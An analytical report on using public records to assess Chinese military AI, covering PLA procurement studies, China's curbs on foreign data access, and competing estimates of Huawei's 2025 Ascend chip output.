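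The findings on universities are probably the most useful to people outside government. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, runs a tracker that rates the risk Chinese universities' military ties pose to foreign partners. Of the 51 universities with two or more contracts, 14 had a medium or low rating and 8 were missing from the tracker. East China Normal University had a low rating but won five contracts, one of them for software that helps unmanned vehicles model their surroundings. A foreign university considering a joint laboratory could use this information without a security clearance.

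Two of the study's inferences are weaker. The researchers found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding on and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent, and concluded that state firms may face more competition than people assume. But notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so lower-ranked bids are not counted and small firms' real success rate could be far lower. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that the bidding data are incomplete.

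The label "nontraditional" is also a weak guide to independence. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold it to a group ultimately owned by iFlytek executives. Two regional governments invested in Sichuan Tengden, whose founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute. The study counts both as nontraditional because neither reports state ownership.

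The prices on the notices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The study may have found most of the small, open purchases and very few of the large ones, but nobody outside the PLA can work out what proportion it found.

### The studies of 2021 and 2026

CSET had tried a similar method four years earlier. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) began with 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched 18,354 public equipment contracts for 14 terms, such as "algorithm" and "unmanned", and used an AI research assistant called Elicit to help sort the results. They found 343 AI-related contracts, 1.9 percent of those searched, and identified 273 suppliers. Most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and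 only 8 percent appeared on American export control or sanctions lists.

Both studies found a large group of young private suppliers that Washington had not sanctioned. Their agreement is useful because the samples are several years apart and the researchers selected contracts differently. The samples could still share a bias, since the PLA posts open tenders partly to attract firms it has not worked with before. State groups have traditionally received the big weapons contracts without competition, and those contracts may never appear in a public notice.

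The rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 is poor evidence of growth, because the later study covered three times as many months and used far more search terms. The PLA was also usually the buyer in the later sample, whereas in the 2020 sample its service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts, and state-owned defence companies buying for themselves awarded most of the rest.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. They described this figure as a minimum. The later study's total of $535.5 million over two years adds up the prices printed in contract notices, so it neither confirms nor contradicts their estimate.

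Award notices name suppliers but give little detail about what the buyer wanted. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied an earlier stage of buying, the requests in which the PLA describes a need and invites companies to bid. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset, checking the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

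Many requests were for software to help commanders decide faster, or for better ways to detect American ships and submarines. Others concerned deepfakes, facial recognition and the recovery of deleted data. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. They did not count requests by purpose because many were vague or covered several, so their account of the PLA's priorities depends on their reading of the notices.

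*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) added requests from as late as 2026. One unit wanted a DeepSeek language model to translate documents and analyse flight paths. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American law barred from export to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that the PLA could not rely on American chips, but the requests show that some units wanted them anyway. Sixteen chips is a small order, however, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that the notices do not reveal how widely the PLA uses American chips. They still conclude that wider access to American computing power would probably strengthen China's military AI. The notices support this conclusion only by showing demand, and the rest of the argument depends on how much additional chips would improve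 the PLA's systems.

### What contract notices cannot show

Secret contracts are the most obvious omission. The 2020 collection gives a rare indication of how many there are, because it included listings marked confidential or secret, though often with little detail. About a quarter of its 66,207 records carried one of these markings. The share ranged from 5 percent of inquiries to 52 percent of notices setting out requirements, and was 12 percent for contract awards. Requirements show which capabilities the military thinks it lacks, which may be why the PLA hides them more often than the names of its suppliers. The collection contains nothing marked top secret, a higher grade. McFaul and colleagues write that their 2025 figures almost certainly understate what the Chinese defence sector buys.

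Contract notices also don't show how well a product performs. An award proves that a buyer chose a supplier, but the product might arrive late, fail its tests or never arrive. Bidders have reason to exaggerate, and the PLA has caught some of them. Its procurement platform published a notice banning one AI supplier, 100 Trust, from all military procurement for a year because the company had submitted falsified materials. Likewise, a buyer may request "intelligent penetration" of computer networks and receive software that only runs standard attacks from a script.

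The notices rarely show whether soldiers use a system after delivery. A unit might buy a targeting program for a demonstration and then go back to its old maps. To find out, an analyst would want a training schedule, an exercise report or a conversation with an operator, most of which the PLA keeps from outsiders. A stolen test report could therefore change an assessment of Chinese military AI more than another thousand award notices.

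Other kinds of evidence can fill some of the gaps. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a trade site's rewritten wire story, says that two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report in November 2026 that cited PLA procurement records. The committees also reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, an AI developer. The story does not explain how the committees knew this or what the visitors discussed. A procurement notice would not contain a record of these visits, which is closer to what an intelligence service collects.

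The 2025 study was missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so McFaul and colleagues compared only May to December of each year. They counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024. The increase could mean that the PLA bought more AI or that it published a larger share of its purchases. The total value rose by 12.5 percent, which is consistent with either explanation.

CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) presents the contracting records as a way to assess what China will do before it does it. The claim is reasonable for small purchases with deadlines a few months away, but much less convincing for war plans, which may depend on decisions Chinese leaders have not yet made.

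### A watchboard for general AI

Procurement studies look back at a fixed period. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET (2022) proposed a permanent system that would watch for signs of Chinese progress in AI as they appeared. They called it a "watchboard", a term for the lists of warning signs that intelligence analysts keep on a threat. It would cover "general AI", which they defined as software that works with some independence in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence.

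Hannas and colleagues gave several reasons for starting with China. Its government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they doubted that it would allow foreign inspections or report an accident promptly. Good data could also prevent overreaction. In the 1950s Americans feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and they worried that similar rumours could start an AI arms race. They added that a watchboard might reveal safety problems on which the United States and China could work together.

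The design begins with a database of Chinese institutes and scientists and the connections between them. Analysts draw up lists of indicators and turn them into search terms in Chinese and English. Software periodically searches the database, the collection of scientific papers, and news and internet sources for these terms, and sends alerts for a person to assess. The team expected to need 100 to 200 terms, including the names of leading scientists.

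Some indicators are easy to observe, such as larger budgets, new buildings, the arrival of foreign specialists and purchases of suspicious software. Others are signs of concealment, such as a well-known researcher or a whole line of research disappearing from public view. Such a disappearance could reveal a secret programme, but a scientist may also stop publishing because she has retired or joined a company.

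The team described two early tests of the approach. In one, they looked at Xiamen University, which an international survey had dropped from its list of general AI programmes after an earlier project there ended. In 2021 they searched their sources and found a new AI institute there with an unusually large number of permanent posts, staff who spoke openly of general AI, and 93 papers written jointly with researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. They concluded that the university was probably returning to general AI. They acknowledged that they had not found an active programme, but thought this made little difference. Their conclusion is plausible, though universities and technology companies often write papers together, and such papers are weak evidence of the research's goal.

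The second test failed, but it is more instructive. Three institutions in Wuhan were among the twenty that published the most AI research in Chinese journals in 2020, and one of them ranked second. The team had noticed a grant of more than $10 million for brain mapping at a Wuhan university but dismissed it as an outlier. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021. Two months later the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a general AI project that would use it. All of this was public. A stolen document would have added little, because the researchers already had what they needed but had not put it together.

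It would be hard to measure how well such a watchboard works. Hannas and colleagues initially did not aim for numerical measures of progress, because experts disagree about what general AI is and have no earlier case to study. Without a definition of success, nobody can count the false alarms. Their indicators also gave a lot of space to brain simulation and brain-computer interfaces. The models PLA units have since requested are language models, which the team had placed in its "mainstream" category with most other AI research.

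### Who should do open-source work

Hannas and colleagues wrote that no liberal democracy had an adequate system for following foreign science and technology through open sources, inside or outside its intelligence agencies. By their account, China has run such a system since 1958, with about 100,000 staff and the United States as its main target. They had an interest in making this comparison because they wanted funding for an American version.

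The agencies have strong advantages. They know which questions classified sources have failed to answer, can compare a public notice with an intercept, and can use the notice to direct other collection. The 2024 open-source intelligence strategy assumes that they will do the work, with the CIA's director in charge. But Hannas, who had done this job at the CIA, argued in 2022 with his co-authors that the agencies had been reluctant to build strong open-source programmes on foreign technology, and that none was suited to run one. They also objected that Washington had long refused to share foreign intelligence with companies, partly because it had no fair way to divide the benefit. In their view, the country could no longer continue this policy because China had become an equal competitor in many technologies.

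A new dedicated agency would avoid some of these problems. Open-source work would be its main business, so linguists and data scientists would not have to compete with the staff of spying and satellite programmes for funding and promotion. It could also write for companies and universities from the start. But because it would be separate from the agencies that collect secrets, its analysts might never learn that a classified report had contradicted them. Hannas and colleagues thought the idea politically hopeless because they saw no will to create or fund a new organisation. They expected a joint task force of existing agencies to last only months.

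They proposed a project outside the agencies with eleven staff. Six would be Chinese linguists, who would collect material, check its quality and write reports. The others would include a software engineer, a database manager and someone to keep in touch with experts. They preferred an unclassified setting but offered to hand the methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation able to take over the task. They expected a team of this size to produce timely warnings about Chinese AI and be easy to expand.

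CSET's procurement studies are good evidence that an outside body can do valuable work on this subject. Its researchers found hundreds of suppliers that were not under American sanctions, without using secret sources. Others have followed, including the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Its *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the PLA sought tools built on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents over six months.

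Unlike an agency, an outside body such as CSET depends on donors for funding, who may change their priorities, and it cannot stop a website from blocking its access. An agency that relied on CSET for routine work could lose the skill to do that work, then find that CSET's grant had ended. It would be sensible for outside bodies to do the broad, published studies while the agencies keep enough linguists to check them and to follow leads that require secret sources.

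### Publishing or classifying the findings

CSET's studies also raise the question of whether to publish what open sources reveal. Publication can ruin a source, which is why Corbett would first ask whether the adversary would act differently if it knew what analysts were trying to find out. With contract notices it might, because a Chinese official who read *Harnessed Lightning* would learn the fourteen search terms and could tell contracting officers to avoid them in titles.

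There is some evidence that the notices have become harder to access. Probasco and colleagues wrote that the requests they had studied were no longer online. They did not give the reason, though Chinese authorities have been restricting foreign access to several kinds of data. But after publishing its first study in 2021, CSET still found thousands of notices from 2023 and 2024, and McFaul and Bresnick had requests from as late as 2026. The PLA also has a reason to keep publishing requests, because it wants bids from companies it does not know and a hidden request reaches fewer of them.

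Classification also makes a finding less useful, because it keeps the finding from university administrators and most companies, who could change what they do if it were published. In September 2024 a House committee described the defence ties of Chinese universities that had benefited from American research money. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua.

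Open publication also lets any reader find mistakes, whereas only a few cleared colleagues could find them in a classified estimate. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, McFaul and colleagues described the rise from 1,039 notices to 1,249 as 16 percent, but it is about 20 percent. The text of *Harnessed Lightning* gives 49,493 public tenders, while the table beside it gives 49,913, and only the table's figure is consistent with the total. Neither error changes a conclusion.

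More serious checks require the documents themselves. When Jamestown shared its research on Chinese military papers with Reuters, reporters verified the papers and found two dozen more cases, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. This strengthened Jamestown's evidence. Procurement records were harder to check, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen for an earlier study, according to the version in BusinessWorld.

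*China's Military AI Wish List* quotes the requests but omits the references, because the documents were sensitive and no longer online. It invites readers with questions to contact Probasco and colleagues. Omitting the references protects whatever access remains, but most readers cannot confirm a quotation or see its context, so they must trust CSET much as they would trust an intelligence agency. CSET could reduce the problem by letting independent researchers who read Chinese examine saved copies of a random sample of the documents, and by publishing how often those researchers agreed with its categorization.

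## China's restrictions on foreign access to its data

CSET could study the PLA's purchases only because Chinese institutions left the records open to foreigners. Since about 2021, Beijing has closed or limited many such sources. Jonah Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Department of Defense, interviewed specialists inside and outside government for *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He warned that tighter controls would make it harder for Washington to anticipate events. Analysts often remember the 2000s and early 2010s as the best years for open sources on China, so part of the decline is measured from an unusually open period. In Mao's time, the CIA relied on smuggled newspapers and the accounts of refugees in Hong Kong.

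### What Beijing closed, and when

The best-known closure involved CNKI, the academic database that CSET used. CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China. On 17 March 2023 its operator told foreign institutions that it would suspend up to four databases from 1 April, according to the South China Morning Post. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), from the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, lists theses, conference proceedings and patents among the material foreign readers could no longer download. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) adds the national census and statistical yearbooks.

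The suspension lasted about a year. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library, reports that access began to return in mid-March 2024. By April the library's readers could open every thesis again. But according to Victor, some journals on national security stayed closed.

Company records became harder to reach at about the same time. Bloomberg (2023) reported in May that overseas users could no longer open the corporate registry data of Wind, a financial information service, or of its competitors Qichacha and Tianyancha. More than ten overseas customers of Wind could still use its other data. Qichacha had begun to ask for a Chinese phone number, and Tianyancha's site opened only from mainland Chinese internet addresses. Analysts need such records to find out, for example, whether a drone supplier belongs to a state defence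 group.

The government itself also publishes less. The Berlin think tank MERICS found that ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 but only 68 percent in 2022. The withheld documents included the new five-year plan for science and innovation, which would help anyone studying Chinese AI. From 2021, courts put only a fraction of their rulings online. In *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, Feng and Douglas (2025) counted hundreds of discontinued statistics, including those on land sales and soy sauce production.

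Many official Chinese websites do not open from abroad, though often for technical reasons. Vincent Brussee of Leiden University tested more than 13,000 government sites from 14 countries. 김 reports in *'인터넷 역만리장성' 쌓는 중국…자국 사이트 외국접근 막아* that more than half did not work normally from abroad, while over 91 percent worked from Shanghai. Only about 10 percent were deliberately blocking foreign addresses. Anhui province, for example, had blocked them on 51 government domains since October 2022.

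In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told data providers to restrict foreign access to several kinds of information, including procurement documents. CSET's later studies suggest that providers did not fully comply or that the order did not cover every site.

### Did American studies cause the closures?

In May 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China had imposed the restrictions at least partly because studies by American think tanks had alarmed senior Chinese officials. Bloomberg's summary of the report names two CSET studies. *Silicon Twist*, from June 2022, used thousands of purchase records to examine the PLA's access to American-designed AI chips. The other study described how Beijing recruits talent abroad. The Journal also named the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

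The claim is plausible, because the order to data providers covered the kinds of records these studies had used. Brussee also thinks that a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang made Beijing warier, because it came when foreigners were making more use of Chinese government material.

But the direct evidence for this account comes from anonymous sources cited by one newspaper, the Wall Street Journal. CSET confirmed that it had relied on CNKI, among other sources, and said it did not know what had prompted the curbs. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) accepts the account but attributes it to the Journal. Victor and The China Project also cite the Journal, so their articles do not confirm it independently.

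Beijing would probably have tightened access to its data even without the American studies, though they may have affected which databases it closed first. CNKI's notice cited rules on sending data abroad that the regulator had finalised in July 2022, only a month after *Silicon Twist* appeared, which is too soon for the study to have been their main cause. Courts were already withholding rulings in 2021, and Beijing also restricted its soy sauce statistics, which no think tank had used to embarrass it. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* identifies geopolitical tension as a main cause, and Victor notes that Beijing's limits on science and technology information coincided with wider American export controls.

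### How publication weakens a source

Chinese officials can learn a study's sources from its footnotes, much as they could learn CSET's search terms from *Harnessed Lightning*. They can then tell the data provider to block foreign accounts or delete the records. The next study has fewer records, and the missing ones are likely to be the most sensitive.

Restricted access can distort trends as well as reduce detail. Suppose the PLA buys 20 percent more AI systems than the year before, while the share of its procurement notices that foreigners can read falls from 50 to 40 percent. The number of visible notices falls by 4 percent, since 1.2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.96. An analyst who did not know that access had been reduced would report a decline in purchases.

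An intelligence agency can avoid the problem by reading the same records without publicising what it finds. Victor suggests that agencies consider protecting fragile public sources much as they protect their private ones, and that officials weigh the benefit of publicising a finding against the risk of losing access. By contrast, Mark Witzke of Rhodium Group, a research firm, argued in The China Project that researchers should not hold back from using accessible data, because someone will eventually use it.

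Whether researchers should name a Chinese source depends on how well known it is. Chinese officials know that foreigners read CNKI, so hiding its name in a footnote would achieve little. If few foreigners have noticed a small procurement site, researchers could save copies of its records before publishing anything about it.

Even if the agencies stayed silent, China could still restrict access to its data for other reasons. The agencies also need public records to check what their secret sources report, and Victor expects the restrictions to make this harder, particularly for reports on how Chinese leaders think.

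### Workarounds and their limits

Some researchers get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a foreign computer appear to be in China. Others buy copies of restricted files from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, but they may be unable to tell whether the files are incomplete or altered. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, warned that even using publicly available information could count as a national security violation under China's revised anti-espionage law. The danger is greatest for researchers with family or friends in China.

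VPNs also make it less clear what counts as open-source work. A page that anyone in Shanghai can open is arguably still public, but a government analyst who disguises his location to read it comes close to clandestine collection.

Analysts can also use substitutes for the data China restricts. According to Feng and Douglas, economists who distrust official growth figures look at the brightness of night lights, box office takings and the operating rates of cement factories. Victor points to records that other countries keep, such as the Taiwanese defence ministry's reports on Chinese military activity. For AI, the equivalents include power use, construction and chip imports.

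However, researchers who lose access to a data source may end up studying a different question. *Researchers grapple with the tightened data landscape in China* (Chen, 2024) describes how Peter Irwin of the Uyghur Human Rights Project used court data to track how many Uyghurs were going to prison. After the Xinjiang court stopped publishing the data, his organisation turned to other subjects, including foreign travel companies. This work uncovered useful information but could not replace the sentencing figures.

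Victor mainly recommends saving material early, including paper copies of books and journals, and training analysts to find new sources. Kai von Carnap, an independent researcher, told Radio Free Asia (2024) that he had turned to language-processing tools to analyse Chinese social media. Such tools also help, because they let analysts read the remaining material faster, but they cannot recover records that nobody saved.

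### What closure costs China

Restrictions on foreign readers also hurt Chinese companies and scholars. Wind and CNKI sell access abroad, and foreign investors use corporate records to check a Chinese firm before investing. In 2023, while Premier Li Qiang was trying to reassure investors, Chinese officials questioned or detained staff of foreign consulting firms. Chinese scholars lose foreign readers when a database closes to users abroad, and since 2016 they have needed their university's approval to collaborate abroad. Universities began applying the rule to online events in 2020.

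In an essay for TIME, CSET researchers argued that closing the databases could also lead Washington to overestimate China. Without good data, they wrote, policymakers would listen to people who assume the worst, and might spend too much countering a smaller threat than they thought. The researchers had an interest in reopening the databases, but their argument is reasonable. Hannas and colleagues made a similar point about the imaginary missile gap of the 1950s.

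Beijing may welcome some of these losses. A 2013 master's thesis available on CNKI was a crucial source for a paper on the origins of COVID-19 that Indian scientists published in 2020. Losing such material harms science, but Beijing has complained that foreigners use open information to support the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, so an official might see the thesis as a good reason to close the database. Most of CNKI became available again in 2024, which suggests that Beijing gave some weight to the harm, though the regulator may simply have finished its review.

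### Hidden records and planted ones

Intelligence analysts call hiding true information "denial" and planting false information "deception." Deception is usually more dangerous, because a researcher who cannot open a database knows that something is missing, while a convincing false record makes her more confident in a wrong answer.

There is fairly good evidence that China has restricted foreign access to data relevant to AI. Beijing withheld its science plan, CNKI suspended access to theses and patents, and the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had gone offline.

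The evidence of deception comes mostly from other subjects. Victor cites the political scientist Jennifer Pan, who observed that party and state organisations had fabricated social media posts that appeared to come from ordinary people. The posts were meant to shape opinion at home. Some economists also think Beijing has overstated annual growth by two or three percentage points, but officials have domestic reasons to exaggerate. The false documents from 100 Trust, the AI supplier the PLA banned, were meant to win military contracts, not to mislead foreign readers.

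None of these cases shows that Beijing plants false AI data for foreign analysts. They are also weak evidence that it does not, because a successful deception would remain undiscovered.

Some kinds of AI data are much easier to fake than others. Few outsiders can test a company's claim about how many chips it used to train a model, but a developer that exaggerates the ability of an open-weight model risks being caught, because anyone can download the model and test it. A fictitious tender would attract real bidders, and a fictitious award would name a supplier whose ownership and staff an analyst could check. Closing corporate registries makes deception easier because analysts lose the records that would expose a false award.

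### Chinese models and papers in 2026

China's AI companies have been far more open than its ministries. In July 2026 Chinese laboratories were producing practically all of the world's up-to-date open-weight language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. DeepSeek had released its V4 model openly that April, and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai had also published weights. ByteDance kept its top products closed, and Alibaba had recently kept its best model proprietary for the first time. The other companies' releases suggested that Alibaba's choice was commercial, not a response to a government order.

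Foreign laboratories can test the open Chinese models themselves, but the weights do not show which chips or data the developers used, or what the developers have not yet released.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers are disclosing less in their papers. Most of CNKI is open again, and the Jamestown Foundation still found revealing papers by Chinese military researchers. But the number of papers is a poor measure of openness, because a company can keep publishing technical reports while leaving out more about its data and training methods.

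Chinese companies may not keep releasing their models openly. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The report, which the Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relied on three sources, all anonymous like those behind the 2023 story on think tanks. Officials had not settled the scope of any limits, and it was unclear whether any would take effect.

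The reported motives have more to do with security and competition than with foreign analysts. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to find weaknesses in Chinese software. In June, Washington had itself barred foreigners from using Mythos. In The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that China would have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous.

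Limits on open models would reduce foreign access more gradually than the closure of a database. CNKI could cut foreign readers off from years of records in a day, but no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Foreign analysts would keep the older models but be unable to test new ones, so their estimates would become less reliable with each release they missed. Transpacifica suggests watching for companies that switch from publishing their best model to releasing only closed versions.

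One of Reuters' sources said officials at the talks also discussed punishing leaks of AI technology under national security law. This could deter employees from talking to journalists as well as foreign spies, leaving outsiders with even less private evidence about the models they could no longer download.

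## How many AI chips Huawei made in 2025

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, also designs Ascend, the best-selling Chinese line of AI chips. It does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. The US government cares about the number because it restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and Huawei's output helps show whether the restrictions work. During 2025, American officials, newspapers, analysts and Nvidia, Huawei's main American competitor, gave figures for that year's output ranging from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

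### The official figure and its rivals

In early June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the number before a House subcommittee. The hearing was open, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), so Kessler could give only a figure suitable for the public.

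The chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei alone or all Chinese AI chips. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Kessler replied that the government put Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips in 2025 "at or below 200,000", and expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. Another member, Ami Bera, called the number surprisingly small. Kessler warned against a "false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The government has not disclosed how it reached its figure.

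A week before the hearing, TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) contrasted Lutnick's number with a much higher one from the *Wall Street Journal*, which had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 chips that year. That figure covered the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, and the buyers included state telecoms firms and ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

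More estimates followed in September. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 chips and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). Three weeks later Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that Huawei would make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output (cited in IEEE ComSoc, *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*). This implied about 300,000 of that model in 2025. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each model, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

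In a report to the American government that The Wire China obtained, Nvidia gave the highest estimate, that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as its central assumption.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure for 2025 | What it counted | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 June 2025 | *Wall Street Journal* | Over 800,000 | 910B and 910C chips due for delivery | Newspaper |
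| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity | Runs the export controls |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 653,000 910C and 152,000 910B chips shipped | Sell research, favour tighter controls |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | About 300,000 | 910C chips only, including some built from stored dies | Unknown |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 1 million | AI chips sold | Wanted to sell chips to China |
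| Date not given | Bernstein | 700,000 | 910B and 910C chips, half each | Advises investors |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 | 910C chips | Helped design the controls |
| April 2026 | IDC, a market research firm | About 812,000 | AI chips shipped | Sells market data |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced | Research institute |

### Why the counts differ

A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. The 910B has one logic die, which does the calculations, and the 910C has two of these dies in one package. So 1.2 million working dies are enough for 1.2 million 910Bs or 600,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis's total is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's in chips but 39 percent higher in dies, because it includes more 910Cs.

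Confusing dies with chips can produce large errors. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of these, at two per chip, leaving 400,000 for other models, for a total of 800,000 to 1 million chips. But this confusion cannot explain the fourfold gap between the Commerce Department's figure and the *Wall Street Journal*'s, because counting dies as chips would at most double the count.

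A factory's capacity is the most it could make in a given period. Deliveries normally fall short of capacity, since a factory may lack parts or orders. Huawei could deliver four times as many chips as China had the capacity to make only because it obtained parts from elsewhere.

Most of the foreign dies came from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker. American export controls effectively prevented TSMC from supplying Huawei, but the Chinese company Sophgo ordered dies and passed them on. Epoch AI estimates the purchases at roughly $500 million of silicon wafers. Patel and colleagues counted more than 2.9 million dies, and McGuire says they were made in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis calls the stockpile a "die bank" and expected Huawei to use it up by mid-2026.

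The stockpile was large enough to account for every Ascend chip in the SemiAnalysis estimates for both years. The firm put 2024 shipments at about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, which together contain 550,000 dies. Its 2025 figures add 1.46 million dies, for a total of about 2 million. Even if Huawei had lost 30 percent of its dies while assembling chips, it would have needed just under 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis believes that many of the dies came from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. But shipment totals don't show where the dies were made, and McGuire thinks it possible that SMIC made few or none for these two models.

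How many chips Huawei had to sell and how many China could make by itself are therefore separate questions. Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely inside China, which fits Kessler's reference to capacity. But in 2025 China's main memory maker, CXMT, produced very little of the special memory that Ascend chips need, so a strict count of wholly Chinese chips would probably have been far below 200,000. "At or below" 200,000 would then have been true, but a surprisingly high limit. The figure makes more sense if it counted chips with dies from SMIC and allowed for foreign memory.

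If officials left out the Taiwanese dies, they probably did so knowingly. The Commerce Department was already investigating TSMC over them, and Reuters had reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Kessler could have told the subcommittee that Huawei also had a large stockpile of foreign-made dies. Without that information, Bera and the other members could not judge how many chips Chinese companies were about to receive.

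Officials may instead have underestimated Huawei's supply of memory. McGuire cites an earlier SemiAnalysis assessment that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would run short of memory. The official number is at the bottom of that range. SemiAnalysis later raised its estimate, and the government has not said whether it did the same.

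### Estimating output from a foundry's capacity

Analysts can estimate how many logic dies a foundry makes from four quantities.

1. The number of silicon wafers it can process each month.
2. The share of those wafers that it gives to the chip in question.
3. The number of dies that fit on a wafer.
4. The yield, the share of those dies that work.

Multiplying these gives the number of good dies, and dividing by two gives the number of 910Cs they could supply.

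Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, a figure they considered conservative. According to Epoch AI, each 910C die covers about 665 square millimetres. About 80 of these fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, excluding incomplete dies at the edge.

Yield is harder to estimate, and it is lowest for large dies. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and the formula gives about 18 percent for a die the size of the 910C's. The real yield may be higher, because a maker can sometimes switch off the faulty part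 of a die and sell it as a slower chip.

If SMIC gave a fifth of its wafers to Ascend, or 9,000 a month, those wafers would hold 720,000 dies. At a yield of 18 percent, 130,000 of the dies would work, enough for 65,000 Ascend 910C chips a month, or 780,000 a year. If SMIC gave Ascend only a tenth of its wafers, the total would be 390,000 a year. With a fifth of the wafers and a yield of 40 percent, it would be 1.7 million.

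The foundry method therefore helps show what is possible but gives only a rough idea of actual output. Analysts can track SMIC's machine purchases and factory construction, but SMIC publishes neither the share nor the yield, and small changes in the values assumed for them produce very different totals.

The arithmetic can also expose errors in published claims. Patel and colleagues wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. But 20,000 wafers would produce only 1.6 million dies of this size even if every die worked. At an 18 percent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.5 million working dies a year, so the claim would be reasonable if "month" were a slip for "year".

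### Estimating output from the supply of memory

Each Ascend chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A 910C takes eight stacks of the kind Huawei had, and a 910B takes four. In 2025 China depended almost entirely on Korean memory, so the number of stacks it had bought limited how many chips Huawei could finish.

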